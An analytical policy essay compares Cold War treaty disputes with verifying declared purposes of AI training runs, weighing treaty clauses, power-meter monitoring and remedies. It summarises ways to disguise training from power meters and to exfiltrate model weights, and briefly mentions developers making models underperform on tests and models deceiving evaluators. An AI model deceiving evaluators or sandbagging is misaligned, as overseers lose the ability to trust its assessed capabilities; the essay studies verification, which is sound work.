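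Whether a state offers a false explanation or a denial probably depends on what it can hide. The Soviet Union gave a false explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar because the building was too large to hide, whereas Russia could keep the truck-mounted 9M729 out of sight and denied everything. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, like the radar, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. But the training run inside is easier to hide, like the missile. A government could admit that the building exists and claim that its chips were answering users' requests, not training anything. The early years of the 9M729 dispute are therefore the better guide to an undeclared run.

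### 2. One design with two uses

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that when outsiders cannot tell a technology's uses apart, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to check whether limits on it are being followed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

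The purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar was unclear from its design. Its placement was the best evidence because a satellite could photograph it, it suited one use much better than the other, and the Soviet Union could not change it without rebuilding the radar.

No feature of a training run seems to be as visible, informative and hard to change as the Krasnoyarsk radar's location. The location of a data centre reveals almost nothing, because people can use a model far from where a developer trained it. The chips reveal little more. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that computing power set aside for climate models could also run simulations for military planning. Scher and Thiergart expect the chips' activity to look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity.

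The training data are the closest equivalent to the radar's placement, because they limit what a model can learn much as a radar's direction limits what it can detect. But satellites cannot photograph the data, so inspectors would need the accused state's permission to examine them and could not easily be sure they had seen them all. The developer could also add new data in a short post-training run, which would cost far less than turning a radar round. Even a thorough check of the data would therefore show the model's purpose only until somebody trained it further.

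A government may also not know the purpose of a training run, whereas the Soviet government had ordered the radar itself. Private companies train many of the largest models, and *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes their laboratories as able to change global security faster than states can regulate them. A government might vouch in good faith for a run whose purpose the company had misdescribed, so proof that the government was honest would not establish what the run was for.

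### 3. A charge based on outside observation

Satellite photographs were enough for the United States to accuse the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar. A photograph of a data centre shows the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what its chips are computing.

A meter on the power supply could show more, even if the operator tried to hide the work. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training from such a meter, using simulated power readings. The most successful disguise varied the work in each step by extreme amounts and hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, their detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small trials, training a model equally well under this disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power. But the method works by detecting a regular rhythm, so other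 work with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training.

Such a meter would help most against a state that denied training anything. It would help less with a declared run, because the state has already admitted to training and the meter cannot show what the model is for. Unlike a satellite, the meter also normally requires the state's consent, because somebody has to attach it to the site's power supply.

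Outside observation could still be enough to support an accusation if it includes spying. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and Baker finds that in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency might similarly obtain a developer's plans, or hear from an engineer that a supposed medical model was learning to break into computers. But a government often cannot publish such evidence without exposing its source. A dispute over a declared run might therefore resemble the Krasnoyarsk dispute in its legal form, since both sides would agree that the run exists. Its evidence might resemble that in the 9M729 dispute, since the accuser would be asking others to trust secret intelligence.

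Inspections could replace some of that intelligence, but they would also expose things the state wanted to protect. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one run there could learn how quickly the country can bring computing power into use and where its bottlenecks are. He expects a vicious circle in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and those doubts lead the other side to demand more access.

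Baker argued more hopefully in 2023 that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large training runs through their chips would be no worse than problems that nuclear inspectors had managed. Under the New START treaty, for example, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. This worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, which inspectors could count without seeing the design. But the evidence of a model's purpose is in the data, code and plans that the developer most wants to keep secret.

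### 4. Time to respond

The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar about five years before it could have operated. It had less warning of the 9M729, though still a useful amount. Baker notes that the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty about five years after development of the missile began, but some two years before testing ended. Five years after the accusation, American officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate.

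A training run would leave much less time, because fifty thousand chips could complete a run 160 times MIRI's proposed cap in about 90 days. The remedy would also be weaker. After demolishing the radar, the Soviet Union could no longer use it to warn of an attack, but a state that deleted a model in front of inspectors could have kept a copy of the weights elsewhere. Daley writes that a system which detects a prohibited run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

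One answer is to count the time available to respond from the start of data-centre construction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites estimates that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. He recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, so that members could respond in time if an outsider started building. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice.

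Construction provides no warning, however, if the data centre already exists for lawful work. William Burns objected to keeping the Krasnoyarsk buildings on similar grounds, since the slowest part of construction would already have been done. This problem is permanent in a country with many lawful data centres.

The time available may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from these as the gap closes. The model assumes that both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that resumed 24 months into it would need only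 5.74 months to catch up.

In Gan's example, each country gains enough from the agreement to pay for the necessary monitoring only while the time to respond is at least 6.89 months, which is true for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and limits on new chips would make the time to respond shrink more slowly. That it shrinks at all is still an important difference from the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because the radar did not become quicker to finish while diplomats argued about it.

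Requiring approval before a run begins would remove much of this time pressure for declared runs. Under the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union could build first and explain later, so it benefited from any delay in settling the dispute. If a run could not start until other states had accepted its declared purpose, delay would instead hurt the state that wanted to train. Other states would still have little time to judge undeclared runs.

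### 5. Two lawful acts with a prohibited result

According to the American account of the 9M729, Russia flew the missile a long way from a fixed launcher and a short way from a truck, and either set of flights could look lawful by itself. A developer could similarly pre-train a general-purpose model for a permitted use and later give it a short round of post-training for a prohibited one. The second run might stay under a cap unless the treaty added the two runs together. Hickey argues that such conversions take few resources because the models have broad abilities. A model for medical diagnosis could become one for battlefield triage, and a customer service model could become one for intelligence analysis. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of flights together revealed a range that the missile already had, whereas post-training changes the model. Whoever pre-trained the model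 might therefore have been honest, and an inspector who approved the pre-training might have made no mistake. In both cases the accuser has to connect the two acts, by showing that both launchers fired the same type of missile or that the second run started from the weights of the first. An accuser with access to both sets of weights would probably find the runs easier to connect than the flights, since a short post-training run usually leaves most of the weights close to their earlier values.

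### Testing the finished model

If a state let inspectors use a finished AI model, they could test it more easily than the radar or the missile. They could give the model thousands of tasks, see what it did, and repeat the tests after a disagreement. Nobody could test the Krasnoyarsk radar because nobody ever switched it on, and checking the 9M729 again would have meant firing a missile or relying on the owner's account of an old flight.

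But a poor result would not prove that the model lacked an ability, since more training might bring it out. Daley points out that giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer can also produce new abilities, without a new training run. A test of a model, like an observed flight of a cruise missile, shows only the minimum of what the system can do.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no equivalent for detecting in advance the harm an AI system might do. Researchers are examining models' weights to try to work out how the models reach their answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive.

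Tests also measure ability rather than purpose. If a declared biology model wrote excellent code, inspectors would not know whether the developer wanted that ability or got it as a side effect of training on research papers and code. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested came from the declared run, just as inspectors of the 9M729 would have had to rule out a specially prepared missile.

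### Whether politics settled both disputes

A sceptic could say that evidence had little to do with how either dispute ended. The United States had its best photographs of Krasnoyarsk years before the Soviet admission of 1989, which followed a change in Soviet policy. The 9M729 dispute ended when the treaty did, without any agreement on the facts.

Daley gives an older example of politics deciding a technical question. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of a complete ban also warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large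 underground cavity. The method was real, but their warnings relied on the assumptions that made it look easiest.

The sceptic is right that evidence alone did not get the radar dismantled. But without the photographs, the United States could not have made new arms agreements depend on the radar's removal, and a Soviet government that wanted those agreements would have had no reason to give it up. We cannot know whether the evidence would eventually have been enough under a different Soviet leader, though it seems to have determined what the Soviet Union had to concede once it decided to settle.

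The politics look less favourable for AI. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on security policy, argues that applying arms control's counts and caps to AI is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology whose inputs states compete for. It also argues that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up. The first point is only partly persuasive, because the inputs NIPP lists include computing power and chip factories, which inspectors can count. The second is more serious, because the Soviet leadership gave up the radar when it wanted something from the United States, and Daley agrees that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

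States have also become less willing to accept inspections since the INF Treaty. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

### Two cases with Moscow as the accused

Two disputes are very few to generalise from, and these two are much alike. In both, Washington accused Moscow, the treaty mainly had to satisfy two rivals, and no independent body could rule on the accusation. They are also unusual, since Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating in the history of the INF, START I and New START treaties, the one about the 9M729. Somebody who studied only the famous disputes would greatly overestimate how often arms control agreements break down.

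Other researchers have used wider samples. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, including cases where states broke them. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compared the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements. Both studies are a better guide than the Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 disputes to how states design inspections, but neither examines how an accuser can disprove a declared purpose, which is where the two disputes are most useful.

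Moscow's counter-charges partly answer the objection that Moscow was always the accused. When Russia questioned the American launchers in Romania, the United States asked to be trusted about equipment that outsiders could not see. Both governments demanded more evidence when they were the accuser, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one country.

Declared purposes have also been tested outside disputes between Washington and Moscow. After Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor, the agency asked Syria about some materials. According to Baker, Syria said they were for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated that they were for filtering acid. The agency could therefore test the explanation without guessing at anyone's intentions. A training run could leave similar records,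 since a developer that buys data, test questions or programming tasks from other firms has to tell them what it wants.

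## Treaty wording that relies less on declared purpose

Agreed Statement F made an inland radar's legality depend on what the radar was for, and six years of argument followed. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid some of this argument by choosing rules that depend less on what a state says a training run is for. Five of the six rules compared here have a rough model in the ABM or INF treaties, and the sixth comes from a Soviet offer. The sample clauses are illustrative and use placeholder numbers. The descriptions of how they would have affected the old disputes, and how they would affect AI research, are inferences.

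### Permitted uses in the drafted agreements

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, so wording on exempt training runs has to come from unofficial drafts.

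The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains:

- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of a model that existed before the agreement;
- a duty to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
- no reporting or approval for smaller runs.

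Article IV, paragraph 4, lets the agreement's technical body exempt "activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and others that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. An exemption can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The paragraph does not mention the post-training limit, so it is unclear whether a hospital group could use more than 10²³ FLOP to adapt an existing model.

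This wording is close to Agreed Statement F, since it names uses and sets no condition on the data, the output, or the number of runs. The safeguard is the approval procedure. The same draft treats research more carefully, since Article VIII permits work on applications such as drug discovery only if the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. A good purpose is therefore not enough. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, one of the drafters acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

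Other proposals would make declared purposes matter less. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post, outlines a treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold and let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving one international project a monopoly on developing AI that matches people across most mental tasks. States would then have fewer national runs to judge but would have to trust whoever controlled the project.

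### A size limit with no purpose exception

> No Party shall carry out or permit a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the run is for. If a run starts from the weights of an earlier run, the FLOP of both runs are added together and count towards this limit.

The INF Treaty's range rule for cruise missiles had no exceptions, and in the 9M729 dispute Russia contested the missile's range instead of claiming a permitted purpose. If Agreed Statement F had also had no exceptions, the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been illegal at any mean power above about 2,500 W, and the Soviet Union could have disputed only the measurements. But the United States and the Soviet Union would both have lost radars that they used to track satellites and check compliance. A flat limit on training would similarly move the argument to the FLOP count, which is easier to settle because inspectors can check the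 chips and the dates.

The second sentence of the clause is meant to stop a state from dividing one large run into several small ones. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. On one reading of their draft, a developer could take an existing model past the post-training limit with eleven runs just below 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval.

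This rule would hurt legitimate research most. Training the DNA model Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would have blocked a model that scientists have already published. Biologists and drug companies would object, and so would governments that suspect "safety" is a way of denying them technology. The idea still has supporters. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

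### An exception tied to features that inspectors can see

> A Party may exceed the limit when training a model only on biological sequences and laboratory measurements, if the model can output only sequences and numbers. The exemption ends if anyone trains the model on other data.

This clause is modeled on the INF Treaty's rule on test launchers, which had to be fixed in place and look different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles. A similar rule would have settled the Krasnoyarsk dispute early. If Agreed Statement F had exempted only radars whose antennas covered the sky overhead, satellite photographs of the antenna's single low tilt would have shown that the radar did not qualify. The INF rule did little in the 9M729 dispute because its conditions applied to the launcher, while the argument was about the missile. Drafters should therefore attach the conditions to what worries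 them, which for AI is the model rather than the building where it is trained.

The clause restricts both the data and the output because either restriction alone is easy to evade. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of four has 256 possible combinations, enough to encode any character of ordinary English text. A developer could convert a library of books into what looked like DNA, train on it, and translate the model's output back. To detect this, inspectors would have to trace samples of the data to real organisms and laboratories.

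Inspectors would also need access to the files, some of which might be patients' records. Scher and colleagues would give the agency's staff supervised access, log what they looked at, and forbid them to remove storage devices or data.

The more text scientists need, the more the clause would hinder research. Models of proteins or weather would qualify under suitable versions of the clause, but a model that reads research papers would not. Companies that sell general assistants to scientists would object, and so would any government that wanted to train on secret data.

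### A limited number of exempt runs at listed sites

> Each Party may carry out two exempt runs a year, each of no more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at sites listed in the annex. It must announce each run 60 days before the start.

The INF Treaty handled research boosters in much the same way, allowing 35 launchers at listed sites with ten days' notice. If Agreed Statement F had allowed each side two inland radars for tracking satellites, announced before construction, the Soviet Union could have announced Krasnoyarsk as one of its two, and the United States would have had to accept it. Building the radar without an announcement would have been a breach in itself, and the 1983 photographs would have proved it. The rule would have made no difference to the 9M729 dispute, because Russia claimed no exemption for that missile.

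This clause limits what a state can gain by lying about a run's purpose, though it does not test the declared purpose. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times the cap and about two and a half times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Limiting the number of exempt runs is a weaker restriction than the limit on boosters was, because 35 launchers could hold only 35 rockets, whereas a state that trained one forbidden model could run thousands of copies. The size of each exempt run therefore matters more than the number of runs.

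Scientists could train a DNA model more than four times the size of Evo 2, but not the declared biology model of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Universities and smaller companies would probably complain that governments gave the two places to favoured laboratories. Developers would also dislike announcing their plans to competitors two months ahead.

### A limit on the finished model's abilities

> No Party shall keep or use a model that scores above the agreed level on the tests in the annex. A Party must halt a run as soon as a saved copy of the model reaches that level.

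The closest precedent is the INF Treaty's rule that a ballistic missile's range is the greatest distance to which it has been tested. A rule based on tested performance would have been useless for the Krasnoyarsk radar until the radar was switched on. It would also have helped little with the 9M729, because the United States would still have had to prove that the long flights took place and that the same type of missile had been fired from a mobile launcher.

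In principle, a limit on dangerous abilities is the best rule for research, since it would allow a protein model of any size that could not do anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer such a limit, but they chose FLOP thresholds because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They give tests a smaller role. Their proposed agency could order a pause if a monitored run showed worrying abilities, and it could use test results to revise the thresholds.

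The main difficulty is that a test can understate what a model can do. The developer has a reason to make the model perform badly, as Russia had a reason to fly the 9M729 a short distance in 2017. The model itself may also deceive evaluators, a risk listed in China's latest AI safety guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

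In the same article, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that would make tests harder to stage. An independent evaluator would work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and checkpoints would apply when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Neither country currently requires this. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer public generative AI services in mainland China. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role during development. Both governments would probably object to foreign evaluators in their leading laboratories.

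### A duty to demonstrate the purpose before the run starts

> A Party that claims an exemption must first show that the model's size, data and tests are reasonable for the run's declared purpose. The run may not start or continue while another Party's reasoned objection is open.

The test in the first sentence comes from the whaling judgment. The burden of proof is assigned much as it was under the INF Treaty, where a canister counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved otherwise.

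This clause would have changed the Krasnoyarsk dispute more than any other. The Soviet Union would have had to explain, before construction began in about 1981, which satellites the radar would track and why it had to be at that site. Even if it had started building without explaining this, it would have had to stop when the United States objected in 1983, instead of continuing for four more years. A similar burden for cruise missiles might have forced Russia to show the 9M729's fuel tank or treat the missile as illegal. It would have had less effect while Russia denied that the missile existed.

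Scher and colleagues come close to this rule. They require the developer to hand over its code and data before the inspectors decide, and they let the inspectors refuse approval if access is insufficient. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or as a procedural violation in itself.

A state could obstruct its rival by objecting to every promising training run. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle would cost $2.4 million a day, although the developer could use them for other permitted work in the meantime. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not require an inspector to give reasons for withholding approval. It gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, but sets no deadline for the executive council's decision. A fairer version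 would require written reasons within, say, 30 days and let a panel of outside experts rule within another 60. The United States and China would probably both resist the panel, since neither likes outsiders deciding questions of national security.

### Physical limits on the site, with inspection

> Outside an approved run, no group of more than 128 chips may exchange data with other chips fast enough to train a model jointly. A site that holds an exempt model may send out no more than 500,000 bits a second, and inspectors may check its cables at any time.

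The ABM Treaty could have included from the start a power limit like the one the Soviet Union unofficially offered for Krasnoyarsk in 1987, enforced by inspectors. The two sides could then have argued about a meter reading instead of an intention. Burns's objection would have remained, because the building could still have taken more power. The equivalent for the 9M729 would have been a maximum tank size, which inspectors would have checked on missiles they chose at random.

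Drafters of AI agreements have taken up the idea. Scher and colleagues would let their agency restrict the chips' speed, arithmetic precision and connections to one another. If the agency still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Limits on connections between chips help to enforce a cap, but they do not help inspectors judge an exempt run, which needs the fast connections. The clause therefore also restricts what leaves the site. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits:

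1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 32 million seconds, or about a year

The same connection could carry a great many protein predictions. A thief could cut the time needed to send the weights over it to about three months by storing each weight in 4 bits, or could carry them out on a two-terabyte disk in a pocket, so the site would also need searches at the door.

The research would go ahead, but more slowly and at fewer sites, because scientists elsewhere could not download the model. Cloud companies would object to limits that made their buildings less useful to other customers, and armed forces would object to the inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical access at sites sensitive for national security, but each state decides which of its sites are sensitive, so other states would again have to judge a claim about what a site is for.

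### How much each rule leaves to a state's word

The table is ordered from the least trust to the most. The order in the middle is debatable because it depends on how good the inspectors are.

| Rule | What other states still have to take on trust |
|---|---|
| Size limit with no exception | Any figures behind the FLOP count that inspectors cannot check |
| Physical limits with inspection | That the weights have not left by another route |
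| Limit on abilities | That inspectors tested the right model and saw its full abilities |
| Exception tied to visible features | That inspectors saw all the data |
| Purpose demonstrated in advance | That a reasonable explanation is also the true one |
| Limited number of exempt runs | The purpose itself, for a few runs of limited size |
| Purpose exception with no conditions | The purpose itself, for any run |

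None of these rules would help much against a run that a state never declared. All of them would also face opposition from people who do not want limits on models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the current dialogue as an arms control negotiation and recommends continued contact between technical experts instead. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* contrasts a scenario called Plan A, which includes compute declarations and a pause in training by 2029, with the much lower expectations of people who have negotiated with China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

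### The case for keeping some purpose exception

A flat limit is the best choice on trust alone, but it would probably restrict science more over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability in language models kept falling by a factor of three a year, and the agency lowered the cap to match, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Evo 2 would then be about 60 times over the limit, even though DNA models would be no more dangerous than before. Restrictions on research might slow the fall, but the cap would still follow progress in general-purpose models rather than in biology.

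An exception also gives states a reason to join and stay, since an agreement that prohibited large medical models would require governments to give up treatments for their citizens. Some exempt runs might help enforce the agreement, as satellite-tracking radars helped verify the ABM Treaty. One example is safety evaluations, which come first on the list of exemptions that Scher and colleagues propose.

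The argument against exceptions is that each one is an opportunity to cheat, and that one successful lie about a training run could do more harm than an unfinished radar. This is a good reason to reject an exception like Agreed Statement F's, but a narrower one seems worth the risk. The treaty could require a state to name a permitted use, meet conditions on data and output, stay below a second, higher cap, and explain the run before it starts. The declared purpose would then be one requirement among several. It would also commit the state to a plan, and inspectors could later compare the model with that plan, as the judges compared Japan's catches with its research plan.

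### Remedies for weights already trained

Deleting a model is a weaker remedy than demolishing a radar. A copy of the weights may survive, and a developer that keeps its data, code and chips could train the model again in months, whereas rebuilding the radar would have taken years.

A treaty could still require an unfinished run to stop, and Scher and colleagues would allow it to resume only with the agency's approval. The state should then have to surrender or delete every saved copy of the model, including those from earlier in the run, and any smaller models the developer trained on its output. Deletion is far more convincing if the weights have been kept at a guarded site with a slow outside connection from the beginning, so the rules about where an exempt run takes place largely determine whether a remedy will work.

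If the state declared its purpose honestly but the model turned out to be too general, deleting the model may be excessive. The state could instead keep it at a monitored site and use it only for the declared work. Inspectors would then have to monitor every request to the model for as long as it existed, which is a heavy burden. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that containing dangerous abilities may prove prohibitively difficult, and that not training such models would be far less burdensome.

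Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept this for the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They would limit further training of those models but let people use them.

Chips are a better target for enforcement than weights because chips can't be copied. The remedies in Article XI of the draft are extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware, sanctions, and a recommendation that other states take "protective actions". Under Article XII, these actions can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack. Neither article explicitly requires a state to delete weights. Losing 50,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, about seven times the computing cost of the declared biology run. That threat might deter a false declaration even if the weights survived. The draft also contemplates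 technology to disable chips remotely. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The draft presumes that development which breaks the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. In a dispute over purpose, this presumption would not apply to a state that obtained an exemption by lying, because that state would have had authorisation. A sentence voiding any exemption that a state obtained with false information would close this gap.

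The other gap is harder to close, because the executive council acts by consensus and its first members are the United States and China. A run does not start if the two disagree about it beforehand, but if they disagree about a violation afterwards, the accused country can apparently block the finding, as either side could in the old commissions. The other country could still act alone under Article XII, but that is a dangerous way to settle a dispute about a model's purpose. Drafters could reduce the problem by making some consequences automatic, for example by keeping the site's chips switched off until both countries agree to restart them.
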